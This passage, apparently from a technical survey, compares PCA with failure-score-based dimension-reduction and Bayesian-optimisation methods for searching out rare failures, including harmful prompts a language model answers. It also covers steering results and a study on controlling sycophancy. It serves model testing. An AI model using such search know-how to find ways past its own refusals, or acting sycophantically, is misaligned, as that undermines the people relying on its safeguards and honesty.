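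Wu and colleagues fitted PCA only to texts that contain the concept. This put PCA at a disadvantage, because subtracting the mean of those texts removes what they have in common, as it would for a set of failing points. But fitting PCA to all the texts made no significant difference. A related method that runs PCA on differences between random pairs of texts scored only slightly higher, at 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering. Even when half the texts contain a concept, differences in subject and wording can produce more variance than the concept does.

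PCA also got substantially worse at detecting the concept when only about 1% of the texts contained it. This is closer to a search for rare failures, although 1% is still far too common to count as rare.

PCA sometimes performs well. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), it was one of the two strongest existing methods on AxBench, raising the steering score by 193% over the unsteered model. The paper's own method, which also uses contrasting data, raised it by 404%. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that PCA trails most alternatives but can outperform them in some tests of where a model stores information.

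### Safety differences in the leading components

Several studies find behaviour that matters for safety in the leading components. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, plotted activations for prompts about positive and negative emotions on the first two components. At the third layer, the two groups were mixed in every model. By the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the models with more than 3,000 dimensions but overlapped in the smaller ones. Harmful and harmless prompts also separated in the leading components, although in Gemma this took a third component.

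*SARSteer* (2025) uses PCA to find a safety subspace in models that take spoken input, then uses that subspace to make a safeguard less likely to refuse harmless requests. Ordinary PCA gave stable results, while kernel PCA distorted the activations so much that the model produced repetitive, useless text. A linear subspace of high-variance directions contained enough of the safety difference for this purpose.

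The variance threshold can even pick out the right number of dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compared the activations of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with the structure of the process that generated their input. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance matched the dimension of the subspaces in which the models represented that process. This is a much more favourable case than a large model processing varied text, because almost all the variation in the small models' activations was related to the task.

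### Contrast data and general text

These results are compatible with the weak results because the data sets differ. In a *contrast data set*, the researcher picks examples that differ mainly in one respect, such as harmfulness, whereas general text varies in subject, language, length and many other ways.

Suppose harmful prompts lie 10 units from harmless ones along some direction, and activations otherwise have variance 1 along it. By the same calculation as for Cook's model, the total variance along this harmfulness direction is 26 when half the prompts are harmful and about 2 when 1% are. If subject matter produces a variance of 10 along another direction, PCA ranks the harmfulness direction first when half the prompts are harmful but below the subject direction when 1% are, even though the model and the distance between harmful and harmless prompts are the same in both cases.

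Researchers often prepare their data so that PCA picks up the difference they want. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes one such procedure for finding a concept. The procedure takes pairs of examples, one with the concept and one without, subtracts one activation from the other, and multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before running PCA.

The random signs matter because PCA subtracts the mean. Let the difference in each pair be d plus some variation specific to that pair, with covariance Σ. Without the signs, subtracting the mean removes d, and PCA sees only Σ. With them, the mean is about zero and the covariance becomes

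Σ + ddᵀ

The shared difference now adds its full squared length to the variance along d, so d can become the first principal component if the difference is large enough compared with the other variation.

Other studies show how easily less controlled data can hide a pattern. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) averaged activations from many games before applying PCA, because variation between games and conditions would otherwise have obscured how activations changed from round to round. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found patterns in PCA plots that were clear for a controlled set of questions about colours but harder to see for ordinary exam questions. When the prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) varied the time horizon of a decision, the first component alone held 44 to 71% of the variance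 at the most relevant tokens.

A tester could build a contrast data set before searching, but the useful contrast is between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. When failures are rare, the tester may have no examples of harmful prompts that the model answers.

### Sycophancy outside the PCA subspace

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to control how readily a model agrees with a user who is wrong. They made 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair ended with the same answer letter, which stood for the user's mistaken choice in one prompt and for the answer the model gave without hearing the user's opinion in the other. They ran PCA on the differences between the paired activations and kept 100 or 150 components, depending on the model.

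Their method splits each activation into a part inside the PCA subspace and a remainder outside it. It multiplies the first part by β² and the second by β, with β between 0.5 and 1.8. Across three models and three data sets, answers were almost always more honest at higher β. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean that honesty never fell as β rose.

The control depended on both parts. With only the PCA part, the correlation was −0.21, and some models gave hardly any usable answers at high β. With only the remainder, the correlation was 0.18, and the method was much worse at making the model less honest. On one data set, Gemma still gave honest answers 23% of the time, compared with 4% under the full method.

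This is weaker evidence that sycophancy lies outside the subspace than it first appears. Keeping only the PCA part removes more than 3,400 of the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and Salfati's experiment shows that this can badly damage a model, whatever behaviour is being studied. The result shows that the model needs the removed dimensions to work normally, but not that they contain the directions that make it sycophantic.

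How Chen and colleagues applied PCA is a better reason to expect part of the behaviour to lie outside the subspace. They first subtracted the average difference between sycophantic and honest activations, and they didn't use random signs, so what all the pairs had in common added nothing to the components. The subspace describes how the difference varies from question to question, and the shared part may lie mostly outside it.

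Chen and colleagues suggest that the subspace also contains noise. They checked which words each of the top ten components makes more likely. One end of the components made words such as "reasoning" and "formally" more likely, while the other end did so for a mix of agreement words and code fragments with no clear connection to sycophancy.

### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Separate clusters on a PCA plot show that a difference is detectable from the activations. A search needs directions that cause failures when it moves along them, and these may not be the directions that separate the clusters.

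Suppose a model fails whenever the first coordinate is above 3, and in ordinary data the second coordinate always equals the first. A classifier can detect failures perfectly from the second coordinate alone, but raising only that coordinate never makes the model fail. PCA would combine the two into one direction, and moving far enough along it would make the model fail. If the second coordinate also varied a lot for unrelated reasons, PCA would tilt the direction towards it, and the search would have to move much further along that direction to reach the failure.

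AxBench allows a comparison of the two abilities because it tests both on the same concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) adds results for two kinds of adapter, small additions to a model that one trains to change its behaviour:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
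| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Shift adapter | 0.571 | 0.867 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.686 | 0.914 |

The adapter results cover only the smaller Gemma model and come from separate experiments, so small differences from the other rows mean little, though large ones are still informative. The linear probe, a classifier trained to recognise the concept, detects it almost as well as the best method but steers slightly worse than PCA. The shift adapter steers well but detects the concept little better than chance.

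*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that directions trained only to make the right text more likely detected concepts better than directions trained on preferences between responses, even though both kinds were meant for steering. This is another sign that a direction's ability to detect a concept may not match its ability to steer the model.

The shift adapter's results are consistent with a direction that has a strong effect but along which ordinary texts hardly vary. Such a direction would be of little use for sorting existing texts, and PCA on those texts would drop it. But detection could also be poor because activations vary a lot along the direction for reasons unrelated to the concept, in which case PCA would keep it. Measuring the variance of ordinary activations along directions that steer well would help distinguish these cases.

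Barez and colleagues raise a related concern about the many studies that extract information from activations, which is that finding information in a network doesn't establish what its presence implies. A direction is useful for a search if moving along it changes the failure score. The score may not change along a direction that perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts, and it may change along one that looks like noise in a PCA plot.

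### The dispute over adversarial images

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers several years earlier. An *adversarial image* is one that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that such images have unusually large coefficients on the low-ranked principal components of ordinary images, and proposed using these coefficients to detect adversarial images. The finding also seemed to suggest that failures lie in the directions PCA would discard.

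Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the coefficients after whitening, which makes even a small change look large along components where ordinary images hardly vary. If a change has the same size along two components, and one has a ten-thousandth of the other's variance, whitening makes the change look 100 times as large along the lower-variance component. A large whitened coefficient therefore shows that an image is unusual in that direction, but not that the change in that direction fools the classifier.

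In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten proposed detectors and disputed the finding. They traced the effect in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to the pixels around the border. These are nearly always black, so they have almost no variance and dominate the last components. An adversarial change that brightens them stands out, even if those pixels have little to do with the error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their adversarial images showed almost no such difference.

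Later work suggests that where failures lie also depends on how developers train the model. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) compares the spatial frequencies of changes that fool different image classifiers. Low frequencies correspond to broad patterns and account for most of the variance in natural photographs, while high frequencies correspond to fine detail. When a classifier had trained on adversarial images, the changes that still fooled it shifted towards low frequencies. In that case, fixing some failures left others in higher-variance directions, where a PCA-based search would be more likely to find them.

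## Choosing directions by the failure score

PCA chooses directions without using the failure score, and PCA-BO uses only the order of the scores to weight its points. Other methods measure how strongly each direction is linked to failure and keep the most strongly linked ones. Several come from engineering, where people estimate the chance that a structure will break. Failure probabilities there typically lie between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁰, close to the range that interests people who test language models.

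### Directions along which the score changes

The gradient of the failure score, ∇f(x), lists how fast the score rises along each coordinate at the point x. The *active subspace* method multiplies this vector by its own transpose and averages the resulting matrix over ordinary points:

A = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

The method keeps the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. For a unit vector v, vᵀAv is the average squared slope of the score along v, so the method keeps the directions along which the score changes fastest, even if the data hardly vary along them.

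In the earlier example, the failure score is 0.02z₁ + 0.5z₂, and PCA drops z₂ because it has only 1% of the variance. The gradient is (0.02, 0.5) everywhere, so A has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector lies within 3 degrees of the z₂ axis. The method also works on a ridge, because squaring the opposite slopes on its two sides stops them from cancelling as they would in a plain average.

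Averaging over ordinary points is a weakness when failures are rare. Suppose the score rises by 10 per unit along the failure direction, but only inside a region with probability 10⁻⁶, and is flat along that direction everywhere else. The average squared slope is then 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 0.0001. A direction along which the score changes by 0.1 per unit everywhere has an average squared slope of 0.01, which is a hundred times as large. The active subspace would therefore mostly capture directions that make some harmless responses score slightly higher than others.

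### The failure-informed subspace

Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, average over failing points instead. A function that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth one. If t is the threshold for failure, this is

h(x) = ½ [1 + tanh((f(x) − t)/s)]

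It is near 1 well inside the failure region and near 0 well outside it, and s controls how gradual the change is. The matrix is then

H = E[∇ln h(x) ∇ln h(x)ᵀ | x fails]

The method first transforms the inputs so that ordinary points have a standard normal distribution, which removes the dependence on units. It then keeps the smallest number of eigenvectors for which half the sum of the remaining eigenvalues is at most 0.01. This rule resembles PCA's variance threshold, but it limits the error in approximating the distribution of failing points. Half the sum is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the true distribution and an approximation in which failure depends only on the kept coordinates.

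Since the failing points are unknown at the start, the method approaches them in rounds:

1. Draw a few hundred points from the standard normal distribution, and compute the failure score and its gradient at each.
2. Reduce s, which makes h steeper, but not so far that only a handful of points still count.
3. Estimate H from the points. Give more weight to those with high h, and correct for the distribution they came from.
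4. Keep the leading eigenvectors of H.
5. Fit a normal distribution to the weighted points within the kept subspace.
6. Draw new points. Take their kept coordinates from the fitted distribution and all their other coordinates from the standard normal.
7. Compute the scores and gradients at the new points and return to step 2, until h is close enough to the pass/fail function. Then estimate the failure probability from the last set of points.

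In step 6, unlike in PCA-BO, the discarded coordinates keep varying as much as they do in ordinary data. If the score starts to depend on one of them closer to the failure region, the gradients at the new points will show it, and the next round can choose that direction.

### Tests of the failure-informed subspace

In the simplest test, the system fails when the sum of all its coordinates is too large. The method kept one direction every time and was equally accurate in 2 and 1,000 dimensions, and for failure probabilities from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰. Two versions without dimension reduction became less accurate as the dimension grew. In a second test, which added a curved term to the score, the method kept two directions. With 1,000 points per round, it estimated a failure probability of 6.61 × 10⁻⁶, compared with the true value of 6.62 × 10⁻⁶.

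The most realistic test was a simulated steel plate with a hole in it, pulled from one side. Its 869 inputs were the load and 868 numbers describing how the steel's stiffness varies from place to place. The plate failed if the stress at a chosen point exceeded a limit, which happened about 3.6 times in a million. Uribe and colleagues needed about 2,400 evaluations of the score and 675 gradients, and their estimates varied by 5% between runs. Subset simulation, a standard method for such problems, used about 16,200 evaluations and varied by 21.5%.

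On average, the method finished with three or four of the 869 directions, though it sometimes kept as many as 12 along the way. The number tended to rise as the points moved closer to failure, where the score was less linear.

The plate's 868 stiffness numbers come from a Karhunen–Loève expansion, which is the equivalent of PCA for a random function and lists its components in order of variance. Shortening this list to as few as 25 components changed the estimated failure probability, which Uribe and colleagues attributed to lost information. So the few directions that determine whether the plate breaks can't all lie within the 25 components with the most variance.

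All three scores slope towards the failure region, even far from it. In the first test, the gradient points straight at the failure region from every point, so rarity unsurprisingly made no difference. If a language model's failure score is flat outside the failure region, every gradient in step 1 is zero, and so is H. Smoothing doesn't help, because the gradient of ln h is a multiple of the gradient of f.

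Where gradients are informative, relatively few are needed to find directions. Uribe and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that finding r directions in d dimensions takes between 2r ln d and 10r ln d gradients. Finding four directions among the 4,096 activations of the smaller Llama 2 model would therefore take between 67 and 333 gradients. PCA needs at least 4,097 points to span all 4,096 dimensions.

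### Methods that need only scores

A tester who can only send prompts has no direct access to gradients. Estimating one by changing each coordinate in turn takes 769 queries in a 768-dimensional embedding space, so 20,000 queries would yield 26 gradient estimates. Sliced inverse regression and partial least squares don't need these extra queries because they use the points and scores the tester already has.

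Sliced inverse regression first whitens the points, so that every direction has variance 1. It sorts them by failure score, cuts the sorted list into slices and averages the points in each slice. If slice h contains a share p_h of the points and has mean m_h, the method computes

M = Σ p_h m_h m_hᵀ

and keeps the leading eigenvectors, which it then converts back to the original units. Along a direction unrelated to the score, all the slice means are about the same. Along a direction on which the score rises steadily, they move from one end to the other.

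Partial least squares looks for the direction whose coordinate has the largest covariance with the score. For its first direction, one multiplies each centred point by its centred score and adds up the results:

w ∝ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

To find further directions, it removes what the first one explains and repeats the calculation. Covariance depends on how far the points spread as well as on how closely the score follows them, so this method keeps some of PCA's preference for high variance. The effect is large for the score 0.02z₁ + 0.5z₂. With plenty of normally distributed data, the leading directions are:

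| Method | Angle between its leading direction and the z₁ axis |
|---|---|
| PCA | 0° |
| Partial least squares | 14° |
| Partial least squares after standardising both coordinates | 68° |
| Sliced inverse regression | 88° |
| Active subspace | 88° |

Moving along z₂ changes the score 25 times as fast as moving along z₁, but partial least squares on the raw data still gives a direction mostly along z₁.

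Both methods fail on a ridge through the middle of the data. The two sides cancel out, so all the slices have the same mean and the covariance with the score is zero. A related method, sliced average variance estimation, can detect a ridge because it compares the spread of the slices instead of their means. Tembine points out that many methods of this family also need restrictive assumptions about the data, such as an elliptical distribution or an invertible covariance matrix. The covariance matrix isn't invertible when there are fewer points than dimensions, so the tester would first have to reduce the dimension, perhaps with PCA.

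A pass/fail score allows only two slices, so sliced inverse regression finds a single direction, which is the difference between the average failing point and the average passing point after whitening. Without whitening, this is the same difference in averages that detected concepts well in AxBench.

### The spread of failing points

El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2021), in *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension*, prove that the most useful directions for importance sampling, a closely related task, can be those in which the failures vary least. A tester who runs PCA on a set of failures and keeps only the directions with the most variance may therefore discard the most useful ones.

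Importance sampling estimates a failure probability by drawing points from a distribution that makes failures common and then correcting for the change. The ideal distribution is that of the failing points. El Masri and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. But in 100 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred failures. They therefore estimate the variance along only k directions and set it to 1 along the others, its value for ordinary points in a standard normal space.

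Which k directions are best? Let λ be the variance of the failing points along some direction. Using λ there instead of 1 reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution by ½ℓ(λ), where

ℓ(x) = −log x + x − 1

This function is zero at x = 1 and rises on both sides. The best directions are therefore the eigenvectors of the failing points' covariance whose eigenvalues have the largest ℓ. These are always the eigenvectors with the largest variances, the smallest, or some of each. A variance of 0.07 has about the same ℓ as a variance of 4.

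For a concrete case, let all the coordinates be independent and standard normal, and let the model fail whenever the first one is above 3. This happens about 1.35 times in 1,000. The failing points bunch just past the boundary because larger values quickly become rarer:

| Among failing points | First coordinate | Each other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.28 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.07 | 1 |
| ℓ(variance) | 1.72 | 0 |
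| Average squared distance from the origin | 10.8 | 1 |

The first coordinate, which is the failure direction, is the only one worth estimating if we judge directions by ℓ. Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean of the failing points and ranks this coordinate last. With a 95% variance threshold, it drops the coordinate in any space of three or more dimensions. If the tester instead subtracts the mean of the ordinary points, which is the origin, the first coordinate has 10.8 times the spread of any other and PCA ranks it first.

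### Experiments on the extreme-eigenvalue theorem

El Masri and colleagues tested the theorem in about 100 dimensions on five problems, three of which involve rare events. For each problem, they drew 500 failing points, estimated the directions and variances from them, and used 2,000 further points to estimate the probability. The table gives the standard deviation of the probability estimate over 50 repeats, as a percentage of the true value.

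| Rare event | Exact covariance | All variances and covariances estimated | Directions chosen by ℓ | Direction of the failures' mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coordinates above a limit | 2.5% | 90% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| A narrow, curved failure region | 2.6% | 84% | 7.0% | 22% |
| Large losses on a portfolio | 11% | 73% | 17% | 13% |

The first event is the example above, rotated so that the failure direction runs along the sum of all the coordinates. Estimating the full covariance matrix gave nearly useless results in all three cases, but one or two well-chosen directions were enough to correct most of the error. Each time, the best directions were those along which the failing points varied least.

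The mean of the failing points did slightly better in the first and third cases, where the theorem gives the same direction. El Masri and colleagues suggest this is because a mean in 100 dimensions has only 100 numbers to estimate, while a covariance matrix has about 5,000.

The curved region shows why one can't use the theorem directly as a search rule. The system fails when x₁ is greater than 1 + 25x₂² + 30x₃², so a search starting from the origin has to move along x₁. The theorem instead selects x₂ and x₃, on which the failing points have variances of only 0.009 and 0.0075, because these coordinates must stay within a narrow range. A search from the origin that moved only along x₂ and x₃ would never find a failure. El Masri and colleagues lose nothing by leaving x₁ out, because they still estimate the mean in every direction and restrict only the variances. A tester would need both the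 mean of the failing points, to know where they lie, and their small variances, to know in which directions they vary little.

The results may also reverse when there are several failure regions. If the model fails when x₁ is above 3 or below −3, the failing points have a mean of zero and a variance of 10.8 along x₁. Because this variance is large, ℓ selects x₁, and ordinary PCA also ranks it first. El Masri and colleagues expect this pattern for separate failure regions in general but did not test it.

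For the first two problems, they also ran the failure-informed subspace of Uribe and colleagues, which did better than their own method and gave results close to those for the exact covariance. It needs gradients, which were easy to compute in both problems. The portfolio problem had no usable gradients because its loss counts how many items pass a limit, and a count changes in jumps. The same is true of a test score that only records pass or fail.

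They obtained their 500 failing points by drawing ordinary points and discarding those that passed, and they did not count the discarded draws in the comparison. Collecting 500 failures takes about 370,000 draws at a failure probability of 1.35 in 1,000, and would take 500 million at one in a million.

### PCA with extra weight on failures

Tembine, who proved the information-erasure theorem, proposes three changes to PCA meant to protect rare events. *Tail-preserving PCA* gives every known failure a weight of 1 + α and every other point a weight of 1, then computes the mean and covariance with these weights.

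Whether this works depends on α. In the example where the model fails when the first coordinate is above 3, the means of the failing and passing points are about 3.29 apart. If the failures hold a share q of the total weight, this gap adds q(1 − q) × 10.8 to the variance along the first coordinate. With α at about 740, the failures hold half the weight, the variance along that coordinate rises to 3.2, and PCA ranks it first. But if the failures hold more than about 91% of the weight, the variance falls below 1 again, because the weighted mean has moved almost all the way to them. The tester is then running PCA on the failing points alone, which has the drawback already described.

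No α works if the spread of ordinary points is much larger than the distance to the failures. Tembine's example has ordinary points at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and the failing point at (0, 1), so the first axis has at least 100 times the variance of the second at any weight. *Expectile PCA*, the second proposal, also keeps the wrong axis here.

Expectile PCA needs no labels. It gives extra weight to points with a large *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between a point and its projection onto the retained subspace. The mean is the number with the smallest average squared difference from the data. The τ-expectile is defined the same way, except that squared differences are weighted by τ for points above it and 1 − τ for points below it. It equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. The method starts with a subspace and computes the τ-expectile of the reconstruction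 errors. Points with errors above the expectile get weight τ and the rest get 1 − τ, a ratio of 99 to 1 when τ = 0.99. The method then reruns PCA with these weights and repeats.

The third method chooses the subspace and a classifier together to minimise an expectile of the loss from the classifier's mistakes. Like tail-preserving PCA, it needs labelled failures.

Tembine compared the methods on 284,807 card transactions, 492 of which were fraudulent. As in AxBench's detection task, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

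| Method | Uses labels to choose the subspace | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 0.62 |
| Tail-preserving PCA | Yes | 0.65 |
| Expectile PCA | No | 0.84 |
| Cost-based PCA | Yes | 0.91 |

The methods ranked in the same order on nine other data sets, including insurance claims, network attacks and faulty circuit boards. Tembine doesn't say how many components the methods kept in the fraud test, and PCA's disadvantage depends heavily on that number and would disappear if every component were kept. The tests also involved sorting existing cases rather than finding new ones. Expectile PCA is the most interesting of the four for a tester, because it greatly improved detection without using any known frauds to choose its subspace.

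### Failures close to ordinary points

Expectile PCA can give a failure extra weight only if the failure lies far from the retained subspace. Tembine proves that it preserves more information than PCA, but assumes that the rare points have the largest reconstruction errors. The synthetic test, in which it scored 0.94 against PCA's 0.51, favours it too. Points count as rare in that test when the sum of their discarded coordinates is in the top 1%, and such points tend to lie far from the subspace.

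Some failures are less conspicuous. Suppose PCA keeps one direction with variance 2 and discards 100 directions with variance 1, all independent and normal, and the model fails when one of the discarded coordinates is above 3. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squares of the 100 discarded coordinates, which averages 100 and has a 0.99-expectile of about 126. About 13% of failing points have an error above that value and get the high weight, compared with 4% of all points.

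Even so, the method can't find the failure direction. The weights depend only on total distance, and the coordinate that causes failures has the same distribution as the other 99. By symmetry, the weighted variance is the same along all 100 discarded directions. It is about 1.26, still below the kept direction's variance of 2, so the subspace doesn't change. A higher τ would raise the variance along all 100 equally, so it wouldn't identify the failure direction either.

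If the model fails when that coordinate is between 0.5 and 0.6, the failing points have slightly smaller errors than average, so they get the high weight a little less often than other points.

Expectile PCA does detect remote failures. Suppose one point in 1,000 fails, and the failing points lie 20 units out along a direction that PCA discards. The ordinary variance along that direction is 1.4, so PCA keeps the direction with variance 2 instead. After one round of reweighting, the variance along the discarded direction is about 24, and expectile PCA ranks that direction first.

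The next round can lose the failure direction again. Once the subspace contains that direction, the failing points have small errors and no longer get extra weight, so the variance along it drops back to 1.4. A tester could avoid this by comparing the subspaces from different rounds and keeping the one with the lowest expectile, which is about 128 with the failure direction and 139 without it. The method also gives harmless outliers the same weight as failures, so in language-model activations, which contain many outliers, it may well use its components on them.

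### PCA on failures of a self-driving truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used PCA to describe failures that other methods had already found. They tested a commercial truck's driving software in a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The test adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Each point in the search space is the whole sequence of errors over an episode.

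Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the errors, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method, based on a diffusion model, caused collisions in only 3.1%, but its failures were more varied and involved much more plausible errors.

Warner and colleagues ran PCA on 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, sorted the results into three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors. When they replayed these sequences, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried, even though the first three components explained only 40% of the variance in errors along the direction of travel. The average failing sequence probably accounts for much of this success, because the conversion adds it back in and it contains whatever all the failures have in common.

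Errors along the direction of travel varied more than sideways errors, and Warner and colleagues conclude from this that they affect the outcome more. The example of the first coordinate above 3 gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Sideways errors varied little among failures, but Warner and colleagues also report that a collision requires a bias to the left. Small variance among failures may mean that an error hardly matters, or that only a narrow range of it causes a crash. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the failures with ordinary errors or deliberately changing the sideways errors.

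The search method also affects the variances. Adaptive stress testing tends to converge on one pattern and repeat it, and here it added an unnecessary bias to the right before the collision. PCA can't separate the effects of the search method from the properties of the truck. Running PCA on the more varied failures from the diffusion model would help, but the diffusion model produced only nine failures in 300 episodes.

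### How many failures it takes to find a direction

Most of these methods need failures before they can identify a failure direction, and one or two are not enough. Let the model again fail when the first coordinate is above 3, this time in 768 dimensions, and let the tester use the average of the failing points as the direction. The first coordinate of that average is about 3.28, but the other 767 coordinates contain noise, which shrinks only as the number of failures grows:

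| Failures found | Random queries needed on average | Typical angle between their average and the failure direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 83° |
| 10 | 7,400 | 69° |
| 100 | 74,000 | 40° |
| 1,000 | 740,000 | 15° |

A budget of 20,000 random queries would yield about 27 failures and an angle of about 58 degrees. If the failure has a probability of one in a million, the failing points lie further out, so 100 of them would give a better angle of 29 degrees. Finding that many would take about 100 million queries, and the tester would have found the first one long before then. The direction would still be useful for estimating the failure's probability or finding more failures of the same kind, but it may contain no information about a different kind.

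With a graded score, this takes far fewer points, because high-scoring points can stand in for failures. In each round, the cross-entropy method, which Uribe and colleagues build on, treats the highest-scoring 1% to 10% of points as failures, moves its sampling distribution towards them and raises the score threshold. If the score rises steadily with the first coordinate, the highest-scoring tenth of 20,000 random points gives a direction about 19 degrees from the true one, although only about 27 of those 2,000 points are failures.

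If the score is flat until the model fails, the best tenth is arbitrary. Before the first failure, the gradients are all zero, the slices have the same mean apart from noise, and there are no failing points to average or weight more heavily. Expectile PCA can still run because it ignores the score, but can only point to whatever lies furthest from the subspace.

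## Full-dimensional, local and random-subspace searches

All the methods described so far favour a few directions, chosen either by variance or by the failure score. A tester can instead keep every direction and use a simpler surrogate, limit how far each step goes, or choose directions at random. None of these alternatives excludes a direction just because ordinary prompts hardly vary along it, though each can miss rare failures for other reasons.

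### Length scales that grow with dimension

*A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (Binois and Wycoff, 2021) sums up the older view that the flexibility of a Gaussian process helps with complicated surfaces in few dimensions but "simply says too little when dimension grows too large".

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced much of this problem to the length scales. A common kernel with one length scale ℓⱼ per coordinate is

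k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²)

In a d-dimensional box with sides of length 1, the squared distance between two random points averages d/6. If all the surrogate's length scales are 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of 0.14 in 6 dimensions, 0.0003 in 24 and about 10⁻¹¹¹ in 768. Hvarfner and colleagues found that in 24 dimensions even 5,000 points are practically uncorrelated under such a surrogate, so the observed scores are almost no help in predicting scores in the rest of the box.

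Their remedy is a prior that favours longer length scales in higher dimensions. The logarithm of each ℓⱼ is normally distributed with mean √2 + ½ ln d and standard deviation √3. The most likely length scale is then 0.5 in 6 dimensions and 5.7 in 768, and the correlation between two typical points is 0.14 in both. The rest of the method is ordinary Bayesian optimisation over all the coordinates.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found a numerical cause for the same trouble. Software fits the length scales by starting from a default value and following the gradient of the likelihood. In a high-dimensional box, that gradient can be smaller than the computer's rounding error, so the length scales stay at their starting value. With a starting value of 0.5, fitting the kernel above failed from 200 dimensions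 upwards in their tests. The Matérn kernel, whose correlations fade more slowly with distance, did not fail until 400. Using starting values that grow with the dimension largely fixed the problem. The old limit of about 20 dimensions therefore came partly from default settings.

Both groups then got good results without reducing the dimension. Xu and colleagues ran the Matérn version on eleven benchmarks with 30 to 388 variables, and it was the best or close to the best of the methods they compared. Hvarfner and colleagues' method came first on three of five tasks with 124 to 6,392 variables. On one of these, which has 388 variables, the surrogate did well without consistently picking out the three that experts consider especially important.

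Long length scales make narrow failure regions hard to anticipate. With a length scale of 5.7, the surrogate predicts a score change of only about 0.18 standard deviations when one coordinate crosses the entire box. It therefore assigns a very low probability to a failure that begins when a single coordinate passes a limit. The length scale would shorten if scores rose near the limit, but not if they stayed flat until the model failed.

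### Sparse priors

A tester who expects only a few coordinates to matter can build that expectation into the surrogate. SAASBO, a 2021 method described by Xu and colleagues, gives the length scales a prior under which most coordinates have almost no effect on the score. A coordinate gains influence only when the data support a shorter length scale for it. In experiments by Hvarfner and colleagues, SAASBO did best on average on test functions with four or six important variables and many irrelevant ones. However, it is slow because it averages over many settings of the length scales. Papenmeier and colleagues limited it to 500 evaluations and stopped any run that took more than 72 hours.

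A switched-off coordinate resembles a discarded direction, except that the search can still change it. The surrogate's prediction and uncertainty barely vary with that coordinate, so expected improvement barely varies either. If the routine that maximises expected improvement starts from random points, the coordinate stays roughly random. If a failure requires the coordinate to be in the top tenth of its range, about one trial in ten will meet that condition by chance, whereas PCA-BO would hold a discarded coordinate at its mean and never meet it. But if the failure requires six such coordinates to be in their top tenths together, only about one trial in a million will meet the condition.

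Sparse priors also depend on the choice of axes. A direction in a sentence embedding can mix all 768 coordinates, with each contributing about 0.1% of its squared length. No small set of coordinates then captures that direction, even if it is the only direction that affects the score.

Estimating a separate length scale for every coordinate can take more data than a search starts with. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) point out in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* that the likelihood depends on the length scales only through the distances between pairs of evaluated points. With n points there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If there are more dimensions than pairs, some changes to the length scales leave the likelihood the same but can change the predictions at untried points, and so which point the search tries next. Ten starting points give 45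 pairs. It takes 40 points to have more pairs than dimensions when there are 768 dimensions, and 92 when there are 4,096. Even then, the data may constrain many of the length scales only weakly.

Tang and colleagues replaced all the length scales with a single shared one. This often improved the search, even on functions that varied faster along some coordinates than others. Separate length scales did better only when those differences were very strong. A shared length scale poorly describes a failure that depends on one coordinate, but it prevents the surrogate from treating that coordinate as irrelevant after a few dozen trials.

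### Trust regions

A surrogate that has learned little does not necessarily send the search to unexplored places. Hvarfner and colleagues proved this for expected improvement in the case where the evaluated points are practically uncorrelated and the next point correlates with at most one of them. Let y* be the best score so far, m the score that the surrogate assumes without data, and s its standard deviation. If y* is above m, the correlation ρ between the next point and the best one satisfies

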